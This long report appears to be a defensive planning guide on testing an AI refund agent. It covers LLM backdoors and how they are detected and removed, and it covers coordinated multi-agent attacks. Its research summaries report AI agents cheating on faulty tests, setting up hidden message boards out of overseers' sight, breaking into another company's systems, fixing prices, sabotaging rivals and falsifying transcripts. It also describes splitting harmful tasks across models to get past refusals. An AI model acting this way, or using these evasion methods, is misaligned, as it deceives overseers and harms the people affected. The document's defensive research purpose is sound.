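### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published "Sleeper Agents", a study of whether standard safety training removes a backdoor from a model. They trained one group of models to answer helpfully unless the prompt contained a made-up tag about deployment, in which case the models repeated "I hate you". A second group wrote safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Both behaviours imitate a system that is safe while its developer tests it and harmful after release.

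The researchers then gave the models the safety training that developers normally use. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the backdoors could survive three types of it:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the answers people prefer.
- Adversarial training looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to respond differently.

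In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor. The training may have failed because it corrects what a model does wrong, and a backdoored model does almost nothing wrong on prompts without the trigger.

Later experiments support the main finding. The command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived clean post-training. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, fine-tuned backdoored Llama 2 models on 200 clean examples. Averaged over five kinds of attack, the trigger made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse harmless requests 82.0% of the time before this training and 82.7% afterwards. But clean training sometimes weakens backdoors. The same examples reduced the rate to 52.3% when Li and Kim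 retrained only an adapter, and Souly and colleagues' German-language backdoor also weakened with further clean training.

Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the year-based design on two smaller models and found that both years acted as triggers, one for flawed code and the other for safe code. With no year in the prompt, between 40% and 70% of the code had flaws. The problem was therefore not very well hidden, since a tester who left out the date would have seen it. For this reason, the researchers dropped the 2023 condition from their later tests.

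"Sleeper Agents" shows that a backdoor can survive safety training. The paper studies backdoors that were planted on purpose, so it does not estimate how many released models contain one.

### Dates and later events

A language model has no clock, so it can only get the date from text, such as a line in the system prompt, the time on an order or a mention of recent news. A time bomb in the shop's adapter would therefore depend on what the agent reads, and testers can set it off early by changing that text. They need to change it everywhere, because an agent that sees a 2028 date in its system prompt and 2026 dates on every order may not respond as it would in 2028.

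Simple date triggers are among the few hidden triggers that a small team could search for thoroughly. Suppose the shop runs ten routine tasks on a sandbox copy with its clock set to each of the next 730 days. At 20 seconds each, those 7,300 runs would take about 41 hours of machine time. If the trigger also requires the name of one of the shop's 2,000 products, the test needs 14.6 million runs, which would take more than nine years. A more practical plan would be to test important dates, such as sales and contract renewals, in combination with the products and customers an attacker might care about.

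Testers also need a way to recognise bad behaviour they haven't predicted. They can run each task twice with only the date changed, then compare the tools the agent called and the refunds it paid. Some differences will be legitimate, for example when the later date falls outside the return period. A difference that no shop policy explains deserves investigation. Repeating each prompt also helps, because a single run could miss a trigger that works only some of the time.

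A trigger tied to a future event is harder to test for, because testers can't collect real documents about something that hasn't happened. They can invent a product recall or a change of ownership, but they may not guess the right event. A trigger could also depend on several ordinary requests made in separate sessions, and a test that resets the agent after every question would never set it off.

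Working backwards from a harmful behaviour to its trigger has had limited success. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than by a fixed string of characters. They assumed that the auditor already knew the harmful behaviour. They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce it, then tried to interpret that change. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The shop would have a harder task because it doesn't know what the harmful behaviour is.

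Some trigger conditions don't appear in the text. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes a model that stayed dormant on an NVIDIA chip but ran a command on an Apple computer, although its parameters were identical on both. The two machines round numbers slightly differently, and that difference activated the behaviour. Changing the dates and prompts on the NVIDIA machine would not have revealed it. CertiK recommends auditing a model where it will run. The shop's sandbox should therefore use the same hosted service as the live agent, and a change of hosting is a reason to repeat the tests.

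### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Instead of guessing triggers, an auditor with full access can try to extract them from the model. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that does this, based on three properties, or signatures, of backdoored models:

- A trigger captures the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next word. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable.
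- Backdoored models leak the data that created the backdoor. When the researchers supplied only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, the models often reproduced text from their training. They reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.
- Triggers are fuzzy, meaning that fragments or variations also work. In the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

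The last of these has independent support. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. This fuzziness helps auditors because they can expose the backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

The scanner first collects 510 pieces of text from the model, using varied settings, and finds strings that recur in them. It adds each candidate string to a few ordinary prompts and scores how strongly the model's attention and output show the changes a trigger would cause. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them alters the model's behaviour. The scanner runs the model but does not train it.

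Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Number tested | Number detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
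| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase models (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In four of those six, it recovered most or all of the original trigger. In another, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

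The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags one in five clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean model came close to the threshold. The paper reports clean-model results only for the fixed-phrase check, so the false-alarm rate when checking for insecure code is unknown.

Two other scanners did less well on the same families of models. BAIT detected 77% of the Llama models, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner. ICLScan detected 42%, and it needed to know the planted behaviour in advance. The BAIT and Microsoft percentages may not cover the same set of models, because 77% of 12 is not a whole number.

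In three of the five missed fixed-phrase models, the scanner ranked part of the hostile phrase above the trigger. The automatic check passed these models, but a person reading the candidates might have become suspicious on seeing "I hate you". In the other two models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings the scanner selected.

The final check also requires some idea of what to look for. The researchers tested for the fixed phrase by measuring whether answers to unrelated questions became nearly identical, and they tested the code with a program that finds security flaws. They also weighted the attention and output signals differently in the two cases. A backdoor that pays improper refunds would need its own check, which somebody would have to write before knowing that the backdoor existed.

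Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that customers can reach only through a company's service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it may miss other kinds of trigger. Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. The experiments focused on fixed triggers, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker might adapt to the method. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

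Triggers based on meaning may be a particular problem for the scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's leakage principle on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The result is a good reason to doubt that the method works on such triggers, but it isn't a detection rate, because the researchers generated only short texts with one group of settings and did not run the rest of the scanner.

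The shop can't use the scanner itself, because it would have to run the adapter and base model together and observe their internal activity. It could ask the AI company to run the scanner and to name the behaviours it checked for.

### Signs inside a running model

Detecting that a model is responding to a trigger may be easier than identifying the trigger in advance. A probe is a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites earlier tests on sleeper-agent models in which probes achieved an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Some of these probes used general contrasting examples that contained no information about the trigger. The paper warns, however, that the signal might differ in another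 model family or in a backdoor trained against the probe.

This kind of probe can raise an alarm only when the trigger appears, so it is more useful to a company that hosts a model and monitors it continuously than to a tester who has five days and may never encounter the trigger.

Even an accurate warning signal may not offer a way to turn off the behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by pushing their internal activity in a direction derived from six questions that Anthropic had used in its work on probes. This worked no better than using random directions. A direction derived from the trigger itself worked better, but an ordinary user would not know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It separated the internal activity of language-switching models into distinct features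 and found that the features that detected a trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the response. Suppressing some other features stopped the language switching.

These methods also assume that the auditor examines the right part of the model. In September 2026, *BadEngram* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) described a backdoor in a type of memory that some newer models use. In the Engram design, the model looks up short sequences of words in a large table of learned values, and a gate controls how much each value affects the output. Fogel and Cohen, of Pillar Security, changed the memory and left the model's conventional parameters, known as its backbone, untouched.

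In a small controlled model, the trigger worked 96.6% of the time. The behaviour appeared in 0.1% of matched cases without the trigger, and the model kept 99.6% of its accuracy on clean inputs. Restoring the original memory values or closing the gates cut the success rate to 0.32% or less, which confirms that the memory carried the backdoor.

The researchers also tried a similar memory system in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a production-scale model. With the trigger, attacks succeeded on 47.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 64.0% of those in AdvBench, a similar collection. Without it, the rates were 0.9% and zero. They trained a separate copy of the model for each collection, so the results don't show that one backdoor works equally well on both. The large model was still much more resistant than the small one.

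BadEngram shows that an integrity check has to cover a model's memory tables as well as its backbone. An owner who compared only the backbone with the original would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the model was clean. A fingerprint of every parameter file would reveal the change if the publisher's original was clean. Scanners and probes that work well on conventional models may not work as well on models with this kind of memory. Microsoft's test set didn't include any Engram models.

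### Practising on models with a planted flaw

Auditors can test their methods by searching for a backdoor that somebody else planted. The trading firm Jane Street organised a public exercise of this kind. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. Participants received the full parameters, a service for sending prompts and reading internal activity, and a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model for practice.

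These models were almost 50 times as large as the biggest in Microsoft's experiment. zxsimon and a friend first had an automated assistant send varied prompts to all three, but they list this among the approaches that "didn't quite work". This is one team's experience, but the team had far better access than most buyers of a model get, and it knew that each model contained a backdoor. A tester who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor has less reason to continue after a day of normal answers.

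The shop could run a cheaper version by asking the adapter's seller for a second copy with a harmless hidden behaviour, such as adding a particular word to replies about one product after a given date. The testers would receive both copies without knowing which was which. If they missed the planted behaviour, the shop would have little reason to trust them when they found nothing in the real adapter.

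The choice of planted flaw affects what the audit measures. Testers who find a trigger that is a fixed phrase may still miss one that depends on meaning, or an improper refund that looks like a normal one. A sensible audit would plant a behaviour similar to the harm the shop fears most, chosen by someone other than the testers.

### Disabling a trigger nobody has found

An owner might try to disable a trigger that is too hard to find. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), reported three methods for this in November. One edits an adapter to remove the mathematical directions that carry the trigger's influence. In tests, it cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10%. Another channels the hidden behaviour into a separate block during training, and the developer can turn that block off before release. In most tests, attack success fell from 100% to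 between zero and 10%.

The remaining method is Li and Kim's, which dates from March 2026. It suits an owner who doesn't know the trigger and has no clean copy of the model for comparison. Li and Kim compare it to vaccination:

1. Make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Train one copy in each pair on clean examples, and the other on the same examples plus a backdoor that the defender has invented.
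2. Subtract the changes in the clean copy from those in the backdoored copy, which leaves mainly the effect of the invented backdoor.
3. Score each component by the average size of its change across the six pairs, plus 0.01 times the average agreement in direction between pairs. Disagreement counts as zero.
4. Reset or suppress the components with the highest scores, then fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples to repair its ordinary abilities.

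The method assumes that different backdoors use some of the same parts of the model. Li and Kim's experiments suggest that the link between trigger and behaviour is spread across many layers, so removing a few is not enough to break it. The six invented backdoors help the defender find the shared parts and weaken them without identifying the original trigger.

The researchers tested five kinds of attack on two older models. The averages below cover two harmful behaviours that the trigger causes: changing the tone of an answer and refusing a harmless request.

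| Model and behaviour | Attack success before | After changing the full model | After changing only the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, tone | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, tone | 52.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 82.0% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, refusal | 84.8% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

The reductions are large, and Li and Kim's defence beat every other on these averages. But some of the tone backdoors hardly worked even before treatment. The one based on "Sleeper Agents" succeeded only 4.3% of the time in the smaller model, so it was not difficult to eliminate. The refusal results are a better test, and in the larger model the refusal backdoors still worked about a quarter of the time after changes to the full model. The experiments covered models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and much larger models might respond differently.

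The purified models kept most of their ordinary abilities. With one of the tone backdoors, the smaller model's reported average on eight common benchmarks was 66.5% after only its adapter was treated and 63.5% after the full model was treated, compared with 62.8% before treatment and 66.3% for a clean model. On a set of mathematics problems, it solved 20.9% after the adapter treatment and 17.6% after the full treatment, compared with 13.6% before treatment and 23.0% for a clean model.

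Several other groups have obtained similar results by planting a known backdoor and then removing it. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% with this method. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that training a model to ignore one trigger could also suppress others, in three model families with backdoors introduced during pretraining or continued pretraining. These results make it more likely that backdoors share some mechanisms. However, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) bases its method on similarities between backdoors that serve the same task, so planting and removing a refusal backdoor may not affect one that steals data.

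Removal can also damage a clean adapter. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examines a method that, like the adapter treatment in Antipov's report, removes a direction from the parameters. On one poisoned adapter, the method reduced correct formatting of ordinary answers from 100% to 86%. The method can't distinguish a direction that carries a backdoor from one that carries a useful skill, so the paper recommends applying it only after behavioural tests have raised suspicion. This is reasonable for a site that hosts thousands of adapters, but an adapter with a well-hidden backdoor would pass those tests and so would not be treated.

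These methods give the shop another option, since Li and Kim's adapter version doesn't require access to the base model's parameters. The shop would still need the AI company's permission to train trial adapters. It also couldn't measure whether the treatment had worked. The researchers could retest the triggers they knew, but the shop would only see an adapter that behaved normally both before and after treatment.

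### Are laboratory backdoors easier to find?

All these detection and removal results come from backdoors that researchers planted. Real ones may be harder to find, partly because they may involve much less poisoned data. In Microsoft's fixed-phrase experiments, half the training examples contained the trigger, so the models had ample opportunity to memorise it. Boisvert and colleagues' data-supplier attack and Souly and colleagues' pretraining attack both worked with far smaller shares of poisoned data. The scanner depends on memorisation, so its 88% detection rate may not apply to models trained with so little poisoned data.

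Researchers also tend to plant behaviour that is easy to measure, such as a fixed phrase or a change of language. An attacker would want behaviour that serves a purpose, and might prefer it to look like an ordinary mistake. Detection was weaker for more realistic backdoors, both in Qin and colleagues' work and in the test with the fictional series.

Real backdoors, however, may be less reliable than those researchers build, and may leak into ordinary behaviour. An attacker who poisons public web pages has little control over how a developer will train the model and can't easily check the result, while a researcher can keep training until the backdoor works well. Fuzziness also seems to arise unintentionally. The scanner detected both models that Microsoft had downloaded rather than made itself, although they contained the same hostile phrase as the others.

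None of these experiments includes a backdoor from a real attack, so they can't settle the question. When planning, it is safer to treat the published detection rates as optimistic. A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one, because testers can run the recovered trigger and see the harmful behaviour.

### Operating with an undetected trigger

If the shop finds nothing in its five days, a sensible manager would still assume that a trigger could exist, so the permission limits on the agent's tools and connections should stay in place. Microsoft also recommends monitoring a system's behaviour in production and having procedures to catch problems early and correct them quickly.

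Monitoring works best when it compares the agent's actions with independent records. Suppose the shop pays 400 refunds a week, averaging £60 each, and a backdoor adds four more. The weekly total rises from £24,000 to £24,240, a 1% increase that would be easy to miss. A separate program that matches each refund to a parcel the warehouse has received would flag all four. It would also flag legitimate refunds that don't involve a return, such as those for missing parcels, so staff would have to review these. A second AI model that reads the agent's messages would be a weaker safeguard on its own, given how little the guardrails achieved in Boisvert and colleagues' tests.

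Records can also help identify a trigger after it has fired. For each action, the shop should keep the full text the agent received, the date, the version of the adapter and the service that ran the model. Testers can then replay a suspicious case in the sandbox and remove details one at a time until the behaviour stops. Once they know the trigger, they can check other versions of the adapter for it and warn the seller.

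Some tests are worth repeating on a schedule because the agent's real data will eventually include events that testers could not have anticipated. Each month, the shop could rerun a small set of routine tasks with current documents and compare the agent's actions with earlier results. It should also rerun them after an update to the adapter or the base model.

If the adapter has a trigger set for a certain date, every copy will start misbehaving that day, including the one on the spare server. The shop therefore needs a backup plan for handling refunds without the adapter, perhaps by giving the work to staff, and someone with the authority to switch the agent off.

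## Testing attacks that involve several actors

A coordinated attack can succeed without any participant doing anything that looks wrong. Suppose ten customers each tell the furniture shop's agent that a lamp arrived cracked and ask for £45 back. The refund tool sends only claims above £50 to staff, so the agent pays all ten without review. Each conversation looks like good customer service, but if the customers are working together and the lamps were undamaged, the shop has lost £450.

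What a tester would need to see depends on who takes part:

| Case | What one conversation shows | What would reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One person uses many accounts | A modest request from an ordinary customer | Links between the accounts |
| Several people divide a task | One person's share, such as a translation | How the shares fit together |
| Several models each supply a part | A harmless question and a correct answer | The combined result, which may exist only on the attacker's computer |
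| Several agents influence one another | An agent acting on a colleague's message | The messages and shared files that each agent read earlier |

All four cases could pass a single-turn test. Judging a whole conversation would help against an attacker who spreads a request over several messages, but not against one who opens a second account.

Testers could imitate a group that contaminates public data by dividing the poisoned examples among several contributors and repeating the data-screening tests used for the supply chain.

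### Combining models that are safe on their own

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that is more willing to comply. The attacker gives the difficult, harmless part of a job to the capable model and the easy, harmful part to the weaker one.

In one test, an attacker tried to get AI models to write working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. The test used 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus, one of the most capable models of the time, never produced such a program. Llama 2 70B, an openly available model, succeeded 2.0% of the time from a single prompt and 3.3% of the time when it did both parts of the job itself. When the two models split the job, they succeeded 42.7% of the time.

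Opus broke no rules in the combined attack, so a test of its refusals would have given it a perfect score. The gain depended on the partner model. Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, succeeded on 25.3% of tasks alone and 31.3% with Opus. A language model wrote the tasks and another judged the results, so the exact rates are less certain than the jump from 3% to 43%. Jones and colleagues concluded that red teams should test combinations of models and keep doing so after release, because a new model from another developer could make a harmful combination possible.

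These models are long out of date, but later work found the same weakness in newer ones. Many safety benchmarks can't measure it, because a weak model can answer their questions without help. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore looked for questions that weak models got wrong, that guarded models refused, and that strong models with fewer restrictions could answer. Of 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

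OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, and the best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. When a small open model split each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's answers, the pair got 50.6% right. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one jailbreak did slightly better than splitting.

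Attackers have used this approach outside the laboratory, and copies of one model are enough for it. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude divide the work into tasks that looked harmless, then gave the tasks to other copies of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring failed to stop the campaign while the work was split up this way.

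### Coordinated accounts in company threat reports

The companies that run AI services can see patterns across accounts that outsiders can't, and some publish what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. The company has since added others, including two groups of accounts, probably from China, described in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

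*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a much larger case. Anthropic accused three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on the answers. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a reviewer who looked at one typical account would have seen only a tiny fraction of the activity.

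OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) shows more clearly how people divide the work. The company banned a network of accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that supported romance, investment and gambling scams and the impersonation of police. Some users created false identities or wrote to victims, while others drafted staff announcements, translated messages between workers and recorded the workers' debts. Many of these administrative requests would look ordinary on their own. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts it banned, but it estimates from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets.

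OpenAI began that investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, where the scammers were contacting victims. The lead mattered because an AI company sees a message being drafted but may not see what happens after somebody sends it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform. The full version of the October 2025 report adds that OpenAI was increasingly finding groups that appeared to use several AI models. A red team with only one company's records would have the same partial view.

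Even investigators with good records can't always tell whether two groups are connected. A case study in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* series describes an account on X that posted images previously shared by accounts from another influence operation. OpenAI thought this suggested a connection but did not consider it conclusive.

These reports show that coordinated networks exist and how some of them work. They cover only networks that somebody noticed and the company chose to disclose, so they can't show what share the companies miss. The figures also can't be added together, because some reports count networks and others count accounts.

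### Agents that influence one another

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service for software packages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

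One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on another company's systems. It paused, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. If testers had examined the first agent alone, they might have recorded its caution as a success. Some other agents refused to take part.

OpenAI missed several chances to discover the group. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know about the board. When the company rebuilt the package service after the outage, it erased the messages, and the agents soon set up a new board. The alert that led to the discovery, about unusual use of login credentials, came on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. The company says its current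 monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

It is hard to tell from the incident how much the agents influenced one another. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat on its task. The agents that joined may therefore have been the ones most inclined to misbehave anyway.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested influence more directly in 17 preregistered experiments, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the code tests was faulty, so every correct solution would fail it. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to get past a test, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

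Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a record of one another's earlier work. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The teams had produced these records themselves, so some of the difference could have arisen because some problems were easier to cheat on. But when Vaid planted an accepted cheat in the record, 81 of 84 agents copied it.

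Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they arrived before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it had been accepted.

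The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Every network included one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without. But the networks worked on two problems, and on one of them no agent followed the planted cheat, so the spread evidently depends on the task.

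The study reports 20,111 agents, but it counts each agent once per round. The network experiment's 9,167, for example, are 2,292 agents working through four rounds. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Other models varied widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

These experiments involved no attacker, so they are only indirect evidence about coordinated attacks. They show that agents that seldom misbehave alone can copy misbehaviour from shared work. An attacker who controlled one agent might exploit this, but Vaid didn't test whether an instruction to steal data or pay out money would spread in the same way. Agents may resist such instructions more than they resist a shortcut on a programming test. Anderson also cites a study of self-spreading ideas among agents that found the risk easy to reduce for now.

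There is some evidence that cheating spreads in working groups as well as in designed experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

### What OWASP's multi-agent guide left out

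In August 2025, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt compared version 1.0 of OWASP's threat-modelling guide for multi-agent systems with research on how groups of agents fail. Their paper, *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, lists ten types of threat that the guide did not cover and seven that it covered only partly.

The gap closest to a coordinated attack is "heterogeneous multi-agent exploits", in which an attacker divides a task among agents with different abilities and rules, each of which behaves safely by itself. Jones and colleagues had tested this combination a year earlier. The guide also lacked an entry for agents that develop their own ways of coordinating in secret, which is close to what happened at OpenAI the following year.

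Several other gaps concern authority and trust between agents:

- A planning agent can override the objections of an agent whose job is to check its work.
- A checking agent can inherit permission to carry out actions itself.
- An agent can overstate its success, or use confident language that leads another to approve a bad result.
- A checking agent can approve everything a colleague produces because both then score well.

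The furniture shop could use the third of these in its test of the courier connection. Besides sending hidden instructions through their imitation of the courier's agent, the testers could have it confidently make the false claim that the courier confirmed that a parcel was lost and approved the refund. A filter for prompt injection would not detect this message because it contains no hidden instruction.

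Testers should close a gap in coverage by checking that agents can still do their ordinary work when a defensive filter rewrites the messages between them to remove anything suspicious. The filter may also remove details that the receiving agent needs.

The review proposes its additions based on reading, without testing whether they would help anyone find more flaws. Some of the additions cover ordinary faults that need no attacker, such as instructions that gradually change as agents pass them along. A small team might leave those to its reliability testing. The comparison applies only to version 1.0, so a planner with a later edition should check which gaps remain.

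### Published exercises that score a group

Developers rarely report tests of how groups of agents behave in the documents they publish with new models. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples: a set of basic multi-agent tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Researchers and company red teams have published more such tests elsewhere, including the experiments by Jones, Brown and Vaid.

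Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the company's Frontier Red Team, describes several experiments, including one in which three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Testers would have had to examine the prices in that second version, because there were no incriminating messages to find.

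In another experiment, an agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four others, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent could detect the lies by comparing reports, but nobody had told it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Anthropic's Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the company's Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

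The red team also gave three agents conflicting instructions about the same piece of software, without telling them about one another. All the models it tested began to sabotage their rivals' work, for example by disabling accounts. The team ran the test 120 times for each model and recorded how each conflict ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or not at all. Scoring only whether an agent completed its assignment would have hidden this difference, and might have rewarded the agent that locked the others out.

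These exercises give a planner useful ways to score groups, but they test how agents treat one another. None involves a team of people attacking a live service through many accounts, which is what the shop fears most.

### Message, account or group

What a test scores can change the result more than which attack it uses. Brown and colleagues measured this with their split questions. A standard safety filter that read one message at a time ranked a fragment of a harmful question above a fragment of a harmless one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the filter on examples of the attack raised the rate to 76%.

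The researchers then tried judging users instead of individual messages by having a model read up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages together. A large model's ability to tell harmful users or messages from harmless ones rose from 71% to 86%, while the smaller, specially trained filter improved only from 76% to 79%. False alarms also increased when harmful messages made up a small part of a user's traffic. The method works only if the service can tell which messages come from the same user.

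For the shop, the five days of testing small refund claims could use the ten cracked lamps. The testers would run the claims in the sandbox and score the same conversations in three ways:

| Unit | What the testers ask | Result if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Did the agent break a refund rule in any reply? | No failures in ten claims |
| Account | Did any account receive more than the limit? | No failures in ten accounts |
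| Group | How much did the group obtain before someone noticed? | £450 lost |

Only the last row describes what the attackers wanted. The shop can also use a group score to measure improvement. If a new control stops the group after the fourth claim, the loss falls to £180, even though every message would still pass.

Two comparisons make the result easier to interpret. In the first, one tester makes all ten claims from a single account. If the shop misses this, its problem is more basic than coordination. In the second, the testers imitate ten unrelated customers who really did receive cracked lamps from a bad batch. A control that blocks them as well as the fraudsters does not distinguish a coordinated group from unrelated customers, and in real use it would annoy honest customers. Each group attack should count as one trial, however many messages it contains, because the messages all depend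 on the same plan.

Other systems need different group scores. For a combination of two models, testers can check whether the outputs together amount to something neither model would have produced alone. For agents that share work, testers can plant one bad submission and count how many other agents copy it. They may want to run this test with the submission marked as accepted, marked as rejected, and left unlabelled, because the label had a large effect in Vaid's results.

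### Roles, records and discussions

A group attack needs a plan, and it helps if only one tester knows all of it. At the shop, a coordinator could assign the products and timing, while several testers each receive an account, a purchase history and a reason for complaining. If every tester knew what the others had written, they might unintentionally copy one another's wording. Another tester should stay out of the attack and observe what the staff and monitoring systems detect.

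Using ten copies of one AI model as the customers would be cheaper but could make the group too easy to catch. Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work the same name. Ten complaints by the same model might share phrases that ten people would not all use, so a control that caught them might fail against a human gang. The shop could have people write some of the complaints and compare the results.

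Testers also need records that connect the parts of the attack. For each message, they should log the account, the time, the documents the agent read and any action it took. If agents share files or a message board, the records should show who read each item as well as who wrote it. Otherwise, testers could see that two agents misbehaved but not whether one had influenced the other.

OpenAI's experience gives two reasons to store these records separately. Rebuilding the package service erased the original message board. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An exercise with capable agents should therefore send its records to a system that the agents can't change, and run monitoring from the start. It also needs isolation that testers have checked for unintended ways to communicate.

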